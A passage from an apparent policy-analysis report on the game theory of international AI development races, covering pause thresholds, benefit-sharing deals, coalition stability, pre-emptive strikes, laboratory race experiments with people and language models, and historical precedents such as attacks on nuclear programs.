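The capability gap determines each side's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. Technological uncertainty, σ, weakens the effect of the gap and of racing on who wins. The winner's advantage, W, is the difference between winning and losing safely, so a safe loser gets 1 − W. The cost of losing control, C, is relative to a gain of 1 from a safe win. Write R for the rival's chance of winning under equal policies. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

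C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))R − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is better when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)R − 1.

With σ = 0.1 and a winner that takes everything (W = 1), these formulas give the smallest C at which each side pauses:

| Leader's chance | Leader, if follower pauses | Leader, if follower races | Follower, if leader pauses | Follower, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 10.8 |
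| 90% | 0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

At 60 per cent, both states race if C is below 2.1. Between 2.1 and 6.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause, and above 6.9 both pause. At 90 per cent, the leader pauses and the follower races if C is between 1.0 and 3.7. The follower is the main obstacle to a moratorium because racing against a paused leader would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent.

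That outcome is less alarming if the states can adjust later. In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained equilibrium, a follower always races until it catches up, while the leader pauses once it is far enough past the safety threshold. In their model, the follower adds no danger while it is behind.

More uncertainty makes pausing easier. If σ doubles while the capability gaps stay the same, the C at which the follower joins a pause falls from 2.1 to 0.9 in the first case and from 3.7 to 1.6 in the second.

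Sharing enters the model through W. If a safe loser gets 0.3, W is 0.7 and the follower's thresholds fall to 1.2 and 2.3. This assumes that the loser's benefits don't reduce the winner's prize, which is roughly true of copied software. If the 0.3 came out of the winner's prize, the thresholds would fall further, to 0.5 and 1.2, because winning would also be worth less.

The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. The poll is weak evidence about C, which depends on whether governments think losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

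### When catching up makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow gap is more dangerous than a wide one when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a wide gap can also be the more dangerous one. In its model, two states each decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state with more knowledge can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. In one example, the risk of disaster is 11 per cent if a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, but only 1 per cent if it deploys a version one step below that limit.

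A follower that is hostile to the leader and has fairly capable technology may gamble on deploying it early. Suppose that each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses and 0 if it wins, and that a follower that waits is certain to lose. If the follower's best version has an 11 per cent chance of disaster and a 20 per cent chance of winning, deploying it once is better than waiting when e is above about 0.35. If the follower caught up, it could deploy something just as powerful with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, so closing the gap would make the race safer.

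If hostility is moderate or the follower's technology is weak, the follower waits. In these cases, catching up makes the race more dangerous because it gives the follower a version worth deploying. The result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' partly because here a state that is behind can cause the disaster itself.

Giving the loser a share of the benefits reduces e, and reducing e never raises the risk in this model. In the example, cutting e from 0.6 to 0.3 would stop the follower from gambling. Helping the follower catch up is a less reliable way to reduce risk. It could also end a knowledge-sharing deal like the one in *The IAEA Solution*, because such a deal may need a moderate gap between the rivals.

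Sharing safety research can also backfire, because a small improvement in safety can raise the overall risk. In an example with e at 0.3, both states avoid their most powerful versions if each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, but always deploy them if that risk is below about 17 per cent.

### How extra members dilute a deal

If a joint project cuts the risk of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent, it saves an expected tenth of the prize, however many states share it. With two equal members, each gains 0.05 of the prize, and with ten, each gains 0.01. If inspections reduce each member's payoff by 0.02 of the prize, joining isn't worthwhile when there are more than five members.

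Smaller shares also deter cheating less, because a member who is caught has less to lose. As in the inspection example, consider a member who would have a 50 per cent chance of being caught and, if not caught, a 20 per cent chance of success. That member needs about 17 per cent of the prize to stay honest, so an equal split can deter at most six members from cheating. If the chance of success is only 5 per cent, it can deter 21. A large membership is therefore practical mainly when most members could achieve little on their own.

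However, extra racers also make having no deal worse, as in the windfall model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources toward speed. A deal among many states could therefore remove more danger.

### Staying out and still benefiting

When the members of an agreement slow down, outsiders also enjoy the lower risk of catastrophe. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied this problem for pollution treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, published an example based on Barrett's work in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to prevent:

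| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A third country does as well by joining as by staying out. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the agreement stops at three members. This agreement raises the total payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, although full cooperation would produce 200,000.

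Payments alone cannot fix this. The three members could pay a fourth country 600 to join and still be better off, because its membership is worth 1,000 to each of them. But each of the three would then do better by leaving. If all ten countries joined, no division of the 200,000 could give each one the 32,600 it would get by being the only one to stay out.

Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) find in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that a penalty for leaving can make a larger agreement stable. In the FAO example, a penalty of 600 would keep four members in the agreement, and one of 12,600 would keep all ten. The members could instead threaten to end the agreement if anyone left, but the threat would not be credible because the remaining nine would get 16,600 each by continuing and only 3,800 each by ending it.

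Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, concludes that a very large group can sustain full cooperation only when the gains are small. He also argues that any treaty able to stop members from leaving can easily stop them from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like an outsider. That argument is weaker for a joint AI project, where a member that cheats secretly could keep its share of the benefits and learn the project's methods.

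AI agreements have two advantages over Barrett's pollution treaties. A limit of three members matters less if only two or three states could build the decisive system. The leader can also deny outsiders money, chips and access to models, though they would still benefit from a safer world. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, similarly used trade sanctions against countries outside the treaty, and almost every country joined.

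### Late entrants and excluded rivals

Paying states not to race can encourage others to enter the race so that they get paid too. Suppose two founders run a joint project worth 0.9, and a newcomer could build a rival program with a 5 per cent chance of winning. If a race again carried a 20 per cent risk of disaster, racing would be worth 0.04 to the newcomer, too little to justify a program costing 0.06. But once it had built the program, the newcomer would receive 0.09 under the Nash solution, which is the 0.04 it could expect from racing plus half of the 0.1 saved by avoiding a race. This is more than the program costs, so the newcomer would gain by building it. The founders would be left with 0.81, hardly more than the 0.80 they would have expected from racing each other.

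The founders could avoid this by committing to pay any newcomer 0.05. A state that already had a program would accept, but building one just to be bought out would lose money. But the founders would find it hard to stick to that limit when a newcomer with a working program holds out for more.

Leaving a capable state out can be more dangerous than paying it. Suppose that states A, B and C have 40, 30 and 30 per cent chances of winning. C gives up 0.06 if it strikes at A, and the strike has an even chance of cutting A's chance of winning to 20 per cent. B and C would split the lost 20 points, so C's expected gain is only 0.04, less than it gives up. Suppose A and B then merge their projects, giving them a combined 80 per cent chance. If a successful strike would give C even odds, its expected gain is 0.12, twice what it gives up. The merger makes an attack more attractive because it weakens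 C and removes the rival that would have shared the gains.

C would now need 24 per cent of the prize to join. A and B would do better to offer it, since together they would keep 0.68, rather than 0.52 if C attacked. A project limited to the United States and its allies could put China in C's position.

### Races among many developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have earned others more. Teams advance over many rounds. Ignoring safety makes a team v times as fast as a careful one but gives it a probability r of losing everything it gains. The fastest team takes the whole final prize, or splits it with any team that ties. Along the way, teams share smaller benefits in proportion to their speed.

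When the final prize is close, two teams are better off if both are careful as long as r is above 1 − 1/v, but careful behaviour tends to spread only if r is above 1 − 1/(3v). With v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. If r is between them, teams tend to become reckless although they would all gain if everyone were careful. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, since one reckless team is enough to beat all the careful ones.

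These figures assume that the loser gets none of the final prize. If the winner of a two-team race gave the loser a fraction t of it, the upper limit would become 1 − 1/((3 − 4t)v). With v still at 1.5, giving the loser a quarter would lower the limit from 78 to 67 per cent. An equal split would lower it to 33 per cent, so careful behaviour would spread whenever it was better for both teams.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, keep the same division of the prize but let careful teams slow down reckless ones, which also slows the careful teams somewhat. If careful teams can stop a reckless rival completely, careful behaviour can prevail under all the conditions where it is better for everyone. This power to stop a rival resembles a credible threat of sabotage. Such punishment can also suppress risks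 worth taking, whereas helping other careful teams move faster avoids that problem in several of the paper's cases.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, find that teams behave less recklessly when a few of them compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Influencing the well-connected teams can then change how the rest behave. The model may describe AI companies, which compete in many markets and can copy what worked for others. It fits two governments in a single decisive race less well, because neither has an earlier winner to imitate.

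## The minimum share under different assumptions

The share a follower needs depends on several assumptions, and a single worked case makes it easier to see which matter most. The numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast.

In the base case, the follower has a 40 per cent chance of winning a race (p = 0.4) and the loser gets nothing (L = 0). The risk of disaster is 20 per cent in a race (D = 0.2) and 5 per cent in a joint project (J = 0.05). Both states value the prize linearly, and neither can strike.

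Racing is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the follower and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to the leader. A joint project yields an expected 0.95 of the prize. The follower therefore needs an expected share, hs, of at least 0.32/0.95, or about 0.34. The leader will accept an expected share of at most 1 − 0.48/0.95, or about 0.49.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the table changes the base case in one way. The shares are those the leader promises, and the leader is certain to deliver them (h = 1) unless the row gives another value of h.

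| Change to the base case | Follower needs at least | Leader offers at most | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Leader delivers with probability 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Leader delivers with probability 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Leader delivers with probability 0.3 | 1.12 | 1 | No |
| Square-root utility | 0.11 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Squared utility | 0.58 | 0.29 | No |
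| Follower's chance of winning is 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Follower's chance of winning is 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Each side overestimates its own chance by 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.41 | No |
| Loser's payoff is 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.39 | No |
| Loser's payoff is −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Disaster risk in a race is 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Disaster risk in a race is 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Joint project is as dangerous as a race | 0.40 | 0.40 | Only at 0.40 |
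| Follower has a weak strike option | 0.34 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Follower has a strong strike option | 0.45 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Inspectors stop only 20 per cent of covert programs | 0.44 | 0.49 | Yes |

If the leader keeps its promise only with probability h, it must promise the follower the required expected share divided by h. At h = 0.5, the follower needs a promise of 0.67, which the leader can accept because it will share the benefits only half the time. No deal is possible when h is below 0.34.

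Sharing can fail sooner if a broken promise destroys value, perhaps because the cheated follower attacks. If a broken promise would destroy half the prize, no share works once h is below about 0.68. The limit is about the same for an honest leader whose rival distrusts it. This leader knows it will hand over the full share, so it offers at most 0.49, which is too little for a follower that puts h below 0.68.

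In the row with equal disaster risks, the range is a single point, so the entire base-case surplus of 0.15 of the prize comes from safety. A range of shares can suit both sides even if only one of them believes that the race is more dangerous. If the leader thinks a race is as safe as a joint project but the follower puts the race's risk at 20 per cent, any share from 0.34 to 0.40 suits both.

In the base case, a more dangerous race lowers the share the follower needs, because the follower reduces the danger by joining and so will accept less money when the danger is greater. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe raises the required share, because the share has to stop either side from deploying too early, and both should wait longer when the catastrophe would be worse.

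A higher payoff for the loser, L, can rule out a deal. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a lagging country might benefit from the first country's work, which would raise L. In the base case, no share satisfies both sides once L exceeds about 0.19. Bova and colleagues illustrate enmity with a value of 0.4, which makes L 0.6. A deal would then be possible only if a race carried at least a 41 per cent risk of disaster.

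These limits assume that the follower gets only its share of the joint project. If it also received the benefits that spill over to the loser of a race, such as cheaper medicines, a deal would be possible again. With L at 0.3, the range would run from 0.19 to 0.39.

Square-root utility widens the range to between 0.11 and 0.74. It would make a deal possible even if the winner could credibly promise no more than 28 per cent, the limit in the example of Powell's model. Even slightly convex utility narrows the range, and no deal is possible if utility is the share raised to a power above about 1.25.

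In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, too, the value states place on winning matters more than the disaster risk. Cutting the risk from 10 to 5 per cent lowers the limit on the first defector's chance of winning only from 74 to 70 per cent.

The same analysis suggests that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might accept an equal agreement. But at the analysis's preferred value of 1.5 for winning, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that leader, compared with 1 from the agreement. The leader would join only if the disaster risk were at least 17 per cent or the follower made a concession. In the table, a leader with the same odds offers at most 0.33, or 0.55 with square-root utility.

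### What the strike rows assume

The weak strike has a 50% chance of success. Success is worth 0.5 to the follower, failure is worth 0, and attacking reduces its payoff by 0.1 in either case. The strike is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15, less than half the value of racing, so it does not affect the bargain.

The strong strike succeeds 80 per cent of the time and reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If it succeeds, the follower's expected payoff is 0.6 and the leader's is 0.4, before subtracting that 0.05. If it fails, the leader wins alone, with a 20 per cent risk of disaster. The follower's outside option is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.43, and the leader's is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.43. Each side needs 0.43/0.95 of the prize, so the follower's share must be between 0.45 and 0.55.

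That result depends on the generous assumption that a successful strike removes all risk of disaster, which is why the values of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to the whole prize. The assumption might hold if the delay gave researchers time to make AI safe. If the 20 per cent risk remained, the strike would be worth only 0.33, barely more than racing, and the range would be 0.35 to 0.61.

The leader might also be able to strike. Suppose its strike has the same costs and odds as the follower's, success lets it win alone with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and failure returns both sides to the ordinary race. Striking is then worth 0.69 to the leader, so it would offer the follower no more than 0.28. If each side expects to strike first, the follower demands 0.45 and no deal is possible. This is consistent with Root's finding that the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable.

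### Changing several assumptions together

Changing one assumption at a time can be misleading. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that this method misses interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. With ten inputs, it also leaves more than 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored. They consider the method adequate only for linear models, and the formula for the minimum share is not linear because it divides by h.

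The effect of fear of defeat depends heavily on how much the follower doubts the leader's promise. When the leader is certain to deliver, lowering L from 0 to −0.5 cuts the follower's minimum share from 0.34 to 0.08. At h = 0.5, the follower needs about 0.67 either way, because a lower L makes it more afraid of losing the race but also more afraid of joining and being cheated.

The next table covers all 16 combinations of four changes: halving the leader's credibility, making the joint project as dangerous as a race, adding the strong strike, and switching to square-root utility.

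| Credibility (h) | Disaster risk in joint project (J) | Strong strike? | Range with linear utility | Range with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | No | 0.34 to 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | No | 0.40 only | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.20 | Yes | None | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | No | 0.67 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.91 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 |
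| 0.5 | 0.20 | No | 0.80 only | 0.64 to 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | Yes | None | None |

Halving credibility has the largest effect on the follower's minimum share. It adds 0.34 in the base case and 0.50 on average across the table, counting shares above 1, which no leader could give. With square-root utility, halving credibility multiplies the minimum share by four instead of two, because each addition is worth less to the follower as the share grows.

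The ranking of the other changes by size depends on whether their effects are measured in the base case or averaged over the table. In the base case, square-root utility changes the minimum by 0.22 and the strong strike changes it by 0.12. On average, the strike has the larger effect, 0.23 compared with 0.17 for square-root utility. But if a successful strike left the risk of disaster in place, its average effect would fall to 0.03. Making the joint project as dangerous as a race adds 0.06 to the minimum in the base case and 0.14 on average.

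Safety has a larger effect on whether a deal is possible. Every combination in which joining is safer than racing has a range of acceptable shares. Of the eight in which joining is no safer, three have no acceptable share and two have only one.

### Ranking the assumptions

The ranking below orders the assumptions by how much the follower's minimum share changes as each one varies across the values in the first table. For disaster risk, the range also includes the case where a race is no more dangerous than the joint project.

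| Assumption | Values tried | Follower's minimum share | No deal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (h) | 1 to 0.3 | 0.34 to more than 1 | h is below 0.34 |
| Utility | Square root to squared | 0.11 to 0.58 | The exponent is above about 1.25 |
| Loser's payoff (L) | −0.5 to 0.3 | 0.08 to 0.49 | L is above 0.19 |
| Follower's chance of winning (p) | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.42 | The sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.19 |
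| Disaster risk in a race (D) | 0.4 to 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.40 | D is below J |
| Strike option | None to strong | 0.34 to 0.45 | Both sides expect to strike first |

The ranking depends on the values tried. If h varied only between 0.9 and 1, credibility would come last, because the minimum share would rise by just 0.04. Disaster risk ranks low because joining spares the follower only its own part of the danger, but the whole surplus in the base case comes from the difference between D and J. Negotiators who want to know whether any deal is possible should look first at safety and credibility. If a deal is possible, the follower's chance of winning has the most effect on how the sides divide the prize.

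### Which assumptions could be measured

Estimates of disaster risk vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent for the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 per cent before the discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites an expert forecast of a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

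AI models' answers vary less than people's. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave 241 models the 2023 survey question, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right, since the models were probably trained on much of the same text.

Most of these figures also don't separate the risk with cooperation from the risk without it, although a deal depends on both. A typical survey asks for one overall probability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that the risk in an uncontrolled race must be higher than the researchers' overall median, and uses 10 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* draws on similar surveys but uses 15 per cent because it counts outcomes short of extinction, such as a permanent loss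 of control.

Suppose experts think that cooperation is as likely as not and would cut the risk to a quarter, as it does in the base case. Their overall estimates would then imply these ranges:

| Overall estimate | Implied risk in a race | Implied risk in a joint project | Acceptable shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.39 to 0.41 |
| 5% | 8% | 2% | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| 10% | 16% | 4% | 0.35 to 0.48 |
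| 16.2% | 25.9% | 6.5% | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| 50.5% | 80.8% | 20.2% | 0.10 to 0.86 |

Someone who accepts the lowest estimate has almost nothing to bargain over, while someone who accepts the highest would take almost any division. Surveys could help by asking the same people to estimate the risk both with and without cooperation. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report of one rare conditional estimate, in which Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Without a matching figure for a world that does cooperate, the surplus from cooperation cannot be calculated from this estimate.

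The follower's chance of winning is easier to estimate because outsiders can count chips and compare the abilities of published models, but they cannot see secret projects or know which method will produce the decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies can estimate a strike's chance of success and its direct cost, but retaliation depends on decisions the victim has not yet made. The speed at which AI spreads to other countries today gives some evidence of the loser's payoff, although a winner might later stop that spread.

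Because the risk of disaster cannot be observed in practice, Tan recommends a larger share than the formula requires. In the base case, the share can rise only modestly above that minimum before the leader would reject it. An expected share of 0.42, the middle of the range, would still be acceptable to both sides if each overestimated its own chance of winning by 0.09, or if the risk of disaster in a race were 7.5 per cent instead of 20.

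Credibility is the assumption with the largest effect and the hardest to measure, because the leader decides whether to pay only after it has won. Inspectors could instead measure how much of the promised share the leader could not take back. In the base case, a follower that securely held assets worth 34 per cent of the prize would not need to estimate h.

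## Evidence from experiments and from history

The minimum shares calculated so far depend on governments responding to gains and risks roughly as the models assume. No government has publicly had to choose between joining others and racing to build advanced AI, so the evidence comes from laboratory games and older rivalries, mostly over nuclear weapons.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of online volunteers in charge of rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player whose company had moved furthest won 100 points,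 and players who tied split the points.

Players also earned points each round. If both chose the safe option, each got 1 point, and if both chose the unsafe option, each got 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. An unsafe choice therefore earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did.

At the end, the winner, but not the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

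Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. Players' willingness to accept a separate gamble did not predict how they played.

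The payoffs help explain why raising the maximum risk made little difference. If both players are always safe, each earns 59 points on average. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize, with only about a 12 per cent chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk, and earns about 97 points on average. Giving the loser about 44 per cent of the prize would remove the gain from that unsafe choice. The experiment did not test a share for the loser, although one would be easy to add.

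People reacted more strongly to each other than to the risk. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had made one in the previous round. This is encouraging for agreements that rely on each side responding to the other's behaviour, but it also shows how one side's recklessness could spread. The link may not be entirely causal, because each choice also depends on what happened earlier in the game.

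The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. It also may not reflect a fear of falling behind. A player who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points per round from unsafe play without risking a setback, so anyone who is far behind has an incentive to be unsafe.

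### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and seven language models played the same game, with each model playing against copies of itself. It used 340 records of play from people and 60 from each model. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

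The next table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five models with published figures. The figures for people leave out the first round. The last column gives the predictions of an evolutionary model similar to the earlier ones of races among many developers.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano | Evolutionary model |
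|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 | 99.2 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 | 98.0 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 | 1.9 |

Neither people nor these five models showed the predicted collapse in unsafe play at the highest risk. One reason may be that the evolutionary model allows only four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. It leaves out players who take one risk to get ahead and then play safe. Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the human results by adding much more randomness to the model, but this makes it a weaker explanation of people's choices.

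Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each model's play also varied much less than people's did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play, and people showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking for five of the seven models, and unsafe play rose by between 50 and 98 percentage points. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, they kept the rules the same but changed the story around them, and unsafe play varied from 0 to about 33 per cent. That model recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent. The seven main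 models may have understood the game better, but they did not take the same full test.

### From players to governments

These experiments are a poor guide to the size of any effect between states. The human players competed for a £2 prize. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. In the models of shared danger, both sides hold back because a disaster would hurt them both. The players also could not negotiate, promise each other a share of the prize or sabotage each other.

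The games are more useful for checking assumptions about behaviour. The evolutionary model failed at the highest risk, which is a reason to distrust exact thresholds, such as the 78 per cent risk above which careful behaviour spreads in one of the many-developer models. Players' responses to a rival's last move are more likely to carry over to governments, which also watch each other closely, though they have more time and more advisers. Language models are not yet good substitutes for people or governments in such tests, because a researcher could get almost any result by changing a sentence in the instructions.

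### Do power shifts lead to war?

Powell's theory predicts preventive war when power is about to shift by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. Statistical studies offer only weak support. *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* (Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel, 2025) reports that fast economic growth and high military spending explain little of the variation in when wars start. Bell and Johnson's 2015 measure of expected shifts in power does predict conflict, but it explains less than 1 per cent of the variance.

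That figure is less damaging to the theory than it sounds, because a factor can greatly raise the risk of a rare event like war and still explain little of the variance. Suppose that one pair of states in ten is going through a rapid shift in power, which raises its chance of war in a given year from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The shift makes war ten times as likely but explains only about 0.4 per cent of the variance. The low figure does show that most shifts in power end without a war, as when Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere during the 1800s.

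Frendem and colleagues explain such cases with a model in which the rising state has to pay for its growing power. In each period, it can arm, which improves its chance of winning a war, or spend the money on something else. If the rising state keeps arming, the declining state can make a series of small concessions, start a war, or offer a "grand bargain", a single generous settlement that lasts as long as the rising state does not arm.

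For example, suppose two states have even odds in a war over a stake that yields 1 per period, and the discount factor is 0.9. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.05 per period from then on. Each round of arming costs the rising state 0.2 and raises its chance of victory by 2.5 percentage points, so it needs 20 rounds to be certain of winning. No single shift is large enough to cause a war in Powell's model. But the rising state could stop arming after a war, so to keep the peace the declining state has to compensate it for the expense of arming. After the first round, the remaining arming costs 1.56 in present value, while a war would cost the two sides 1 in total, so the declining state would rather fight. The same is true whenever at least eight rounds remain.

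This threat makes a grand bargain possible. Both sides would prefer any permanent split that gives the declining state between 45 and 54.5 per cent, because it avoids war and arming. Because war and a bargain are possible under the same conditions, a measure of shifting power cannot predict which will happen.

Frendem and colleagues illustrate this with Britain and Russia in Central Asia. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895. New railways then threatened to let Russia move large armies into the region, and in 1907 the two countries settled all their disputes there, which covered about 3.5 million square kilometres. The case fits the model but is not strong proof of it, because Russia's recent defeat by Japan and Britain's growing fear of Germany could also explain the agreement.

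The threat of war works in this model because many shifts in power are still to come when the rising state breaks the deal. If one AI breakthrough settled the balance of power, the declining state would discover the violation too late to respond. Frendem and colleagues also find that large, rapid shifts outside the states' control rule out a grand bargain. The history of peaceful transitions is therefore more reassuring if AI changes the balance of power in many small steps.

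### Attacks on nuclear programs

The closest precedent for a strike on an AI project is an attack on a nuclear program. There were 16 recorded attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. Most took place during wars already under way, and only two happened in peacetime, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Israel carried out both, destroying Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007.

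The peacetime attacks hit their targets but delayed the nuclear programs only modestly. Wartime attacks were less successful, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the most important sites were. Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence about q, the probability that a strike achieves its delay. Even if q were only 0.5, two strikes would both succeed one time in four. Governments also tend to attack when they expect to succeed, so q would probably have been lower for the strikes they decided against.

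Osirak shows why destroying a target may achieve little. The reactor was not meant to produce plutonium for weapons, although it could have given Iraq useful experience. After the attack, Iraq began a much more determined effort to build a bomb and was close to succeeding when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. A strike on an AI project could similarly persuade the victim's government to spend more. In the earlier sabotage example, a successful strike raised the follower's chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent. If the leader's response limited that rise to 40 per cent, the follower would gain 0.04 on average from the strike but lose 0.06, so the strike would not be worthwhile.

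Covert action has a mixed record too. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* reports that at least four countries have also captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programs.

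There is less historical evidence about k, the cost of a strike to the attacker. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It finds that neither possible retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways, and they were willing to accept substantial costs. Governments cared more about what a strike would prevent than about k.

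This finding is hard to apply to the United States and China because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on states without nuclear weapons. Retaliation by a nuclear power could be far worse than anything those attackers had to fear. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but attacked neither. According to Good Authority, states rarely attack a nuclear program unless the two sides have a history of violent conflict. American and Chinese forces have not fought each other since the Korean War.

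The past strikes that delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, but early strikes are the hardest to justify under international law and the most likely to bring condemnation. If an attacker waits for better evidence of danger, its q may fall just as the attack becomes easier to defend politically.

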